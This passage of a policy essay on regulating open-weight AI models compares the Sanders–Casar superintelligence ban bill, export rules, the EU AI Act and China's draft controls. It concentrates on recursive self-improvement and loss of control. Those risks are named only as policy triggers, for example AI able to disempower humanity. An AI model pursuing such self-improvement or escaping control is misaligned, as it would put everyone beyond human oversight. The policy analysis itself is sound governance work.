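Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. On 23 September 2026, they introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Some outlets date its introduction to 3 September, but Sanders's office still called the bill "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

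Casar and Sanders's bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place, the bill would also pause work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, companies would need a charter from the department. They would also need its approval before each public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

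The threshold is low for a rule about the most advanced AI. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, is above it.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, he promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But news reports describe a provision about a system's ability to modify its own functions. Roll Call says the bill would ban this ability as one of several "precursor characteristics". Stan describes it as a warning sign to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban.

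Neither version matches the danger well. A program that rewrites its own instructions to sort emails better modifies its own functions but is probably harmless. Juniper could design and train a far more capable successor without changing itself.

Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention open weights, but publishing weights would probably count as deployment. Another Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, explicitly defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system (text on congress.wiki). The summary also extends "superintelligence" to systems that people could "easily" modify to match human abilities. If that wording applies, it matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to modify it, and the developer would have to predict whether somebody will succeed.

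When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress. It would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump had told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

### The rules side by side

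The table sets these rules and proposals against the two conditions of the test.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Do legitimate uses count? | Does self-improvement count? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice, 2024 | A risk indicator passes a level set in advance | Yes; risks must substantially outweigh benefits | Not by name, but officials could add it | Federal government |
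| US export rule, January 2025, withdrawn | Exporting unpublished weights of a model above 10^26 operations | Yes; they were the reason for exempting published weights | Not as a trigger | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation | Mainly through lighter duties for weaker open models | Yes, as a risk to assess | The developer, unless the Commission steps in |
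| State laws | A large developer with a very powerful model | No | Only indirectly in California, through loss of control | The developer; the state enforces disclosure |
| China's draft | 10^26 operations, two trillion weights or a top-ten rank | Partly, through automatic licences for open-source exports | No, though self-replication can lead to a ban | Government ministries |
| Amodei's testing | Sufficient capability | Only by exempting weaker models | Not by name; alignment tests may touch on it | The government, in Anthropic's plan |
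| *Beyond the Binary* | A risk assessment for each model | Yes, as a reason to open a model as far as safety allows | If the assessment covers it | Developers and evaluators, under shared standards |
| Manhattan Institute's exchange | A company claims antitrust protection | Yes; serving them is the aim | Only if evaluators test for it | Independent evaluators |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations for the pause; human-beating or catastrophic ability for the ban | No | Yes, according to Casar | A new federal department |

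The EU comes closest to covering both legitimate uses and self-improvement. The rules that give legitimate uses the most weight don't mention self-improvement. Legitimate uses get no weight in the bill most concerned with self-improvement. No rule or proposal in the table would stop a release because of an expert warning alone, although experts would carry out many of the tests.

### What could officials still control?

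Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but concludes that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". For self-improvement, the places where officials could act seem to be the developer before it publishes, the sites that offer the download, the companies that rent out computing power, and the chipmakers.

A restriction would work best if it applied to the developer while the weights are still private, because there is only one copy to guard. Restricting download sites would be much less effective. NTIA suggested that the government could make these sites remove restricted weights, but that would mainly stop casual users.

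Controlling access to computing power is more promising against self-improvement than against other dangers. Automating AI research would take thousands of chips running for months, while writing a phishing email takes one copy of a model a few seconds. Officials could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent chips on that scale and ask them what the chips are for. Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, partly because this would hamper the training of models that American law cannot reach.

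Such measures could reduce the danger from published weights without taking them away from a hospital or a delivery company. NTIA recommended considering whether intervening further along would address a risk better than restricting the weights. But chip controls do little about organisations that already have plenty of chips, and those are the most worrying ones for self-improvement. More efficient software would also lower the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and Amodei himself describes chip smuggling as rampant.

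### Does a ban bind only the law-abiding?

When Amodei wrote, officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He objected that this would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Companies like DoorDash would obey the ban, but a criminal abroad would download the model anyway. People often make the same objection to any restriction on open weights.

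The fact that criminals ignore the law is a strong argument against banning use, but a restriction on publication applies to developers. Only a small number of companies can train a model like Juniper, and they have offices, customers and a lot to lose. If they comply, a criminal has nothing to download. He could still steal the weights or wait for another developer to publish a similar model, but both take time.

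The argument is also weaker for self-improvement than for Amodei's examples of cyberattacks and biological weapons. An organisation with enough chips to run an automated laboratory may well be a legitimate business that wants to overtake a competitor, and a rule on how it may use the model would bind it. Foreign governments are an exception, since they have the chips and need not obey American law.

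Foreign developers are the larger problem. If a Chinese company publishes an equally good model four months after Juniper would have come out, an American restriction delays open access to a model that good by roughly four months, and American users who want open weights switch to the Chinese model. *Model Panic* warns that fear of open models cedes ground to China in this way. NTIA concluded, more cautiously, that whether restrictions work depends largely on other countries agreeing about them. Amodei accepts this for his own proposal, since he thinks mandatory testing must be global to be effective and so must include the Chinese Communist Party.

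### Will China limit its own releases?

Observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025. Yet Webster (2026) wrote in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the open releases "have kept coming". Evidence of a change has grown stronger since the summer. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, recounts an early July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report appeared, Xi Jinping urged his audience in Shanghai to encourage open source and, in the same speech, warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China.

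In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft export controls as a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. "Potential" is the right word, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the ministries released the draft, although the model has more than two trillion weights. Companies have to register exports of the listed technologies while the rules are pending. But it isn't clear that posting weights for anyone to download counts as an export. A question on the registration form about transfers made without a contract is only a hint that it does.

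Commercial pressure may restrict Chinese releases more than the ministries do. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an argument that Chinese laboratories cannot afford to keep giving away models that are expensive to train. Some already withhold the weights of their latest models. The article predicts that China will open some models and close others, since both serve the national interest. Releasing weights wins users abroad. Chinese officials also present AI as help for developing countries, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* connects this policy with the idea of open weights as a "digital public good".

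If Beijing grants the automatic licences freely, an American restriction on Juniper would still be effective only until the next good Chinese release. If Beijing starts refusing them for the strongest models, both countries would be holding back similar systems, even without a treaty and for somewhat different reasons. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too. An automated laboratory that nobody controls would be just as dangerous to China, but the Chinese government might also want to be the first to have an automated laboratory.
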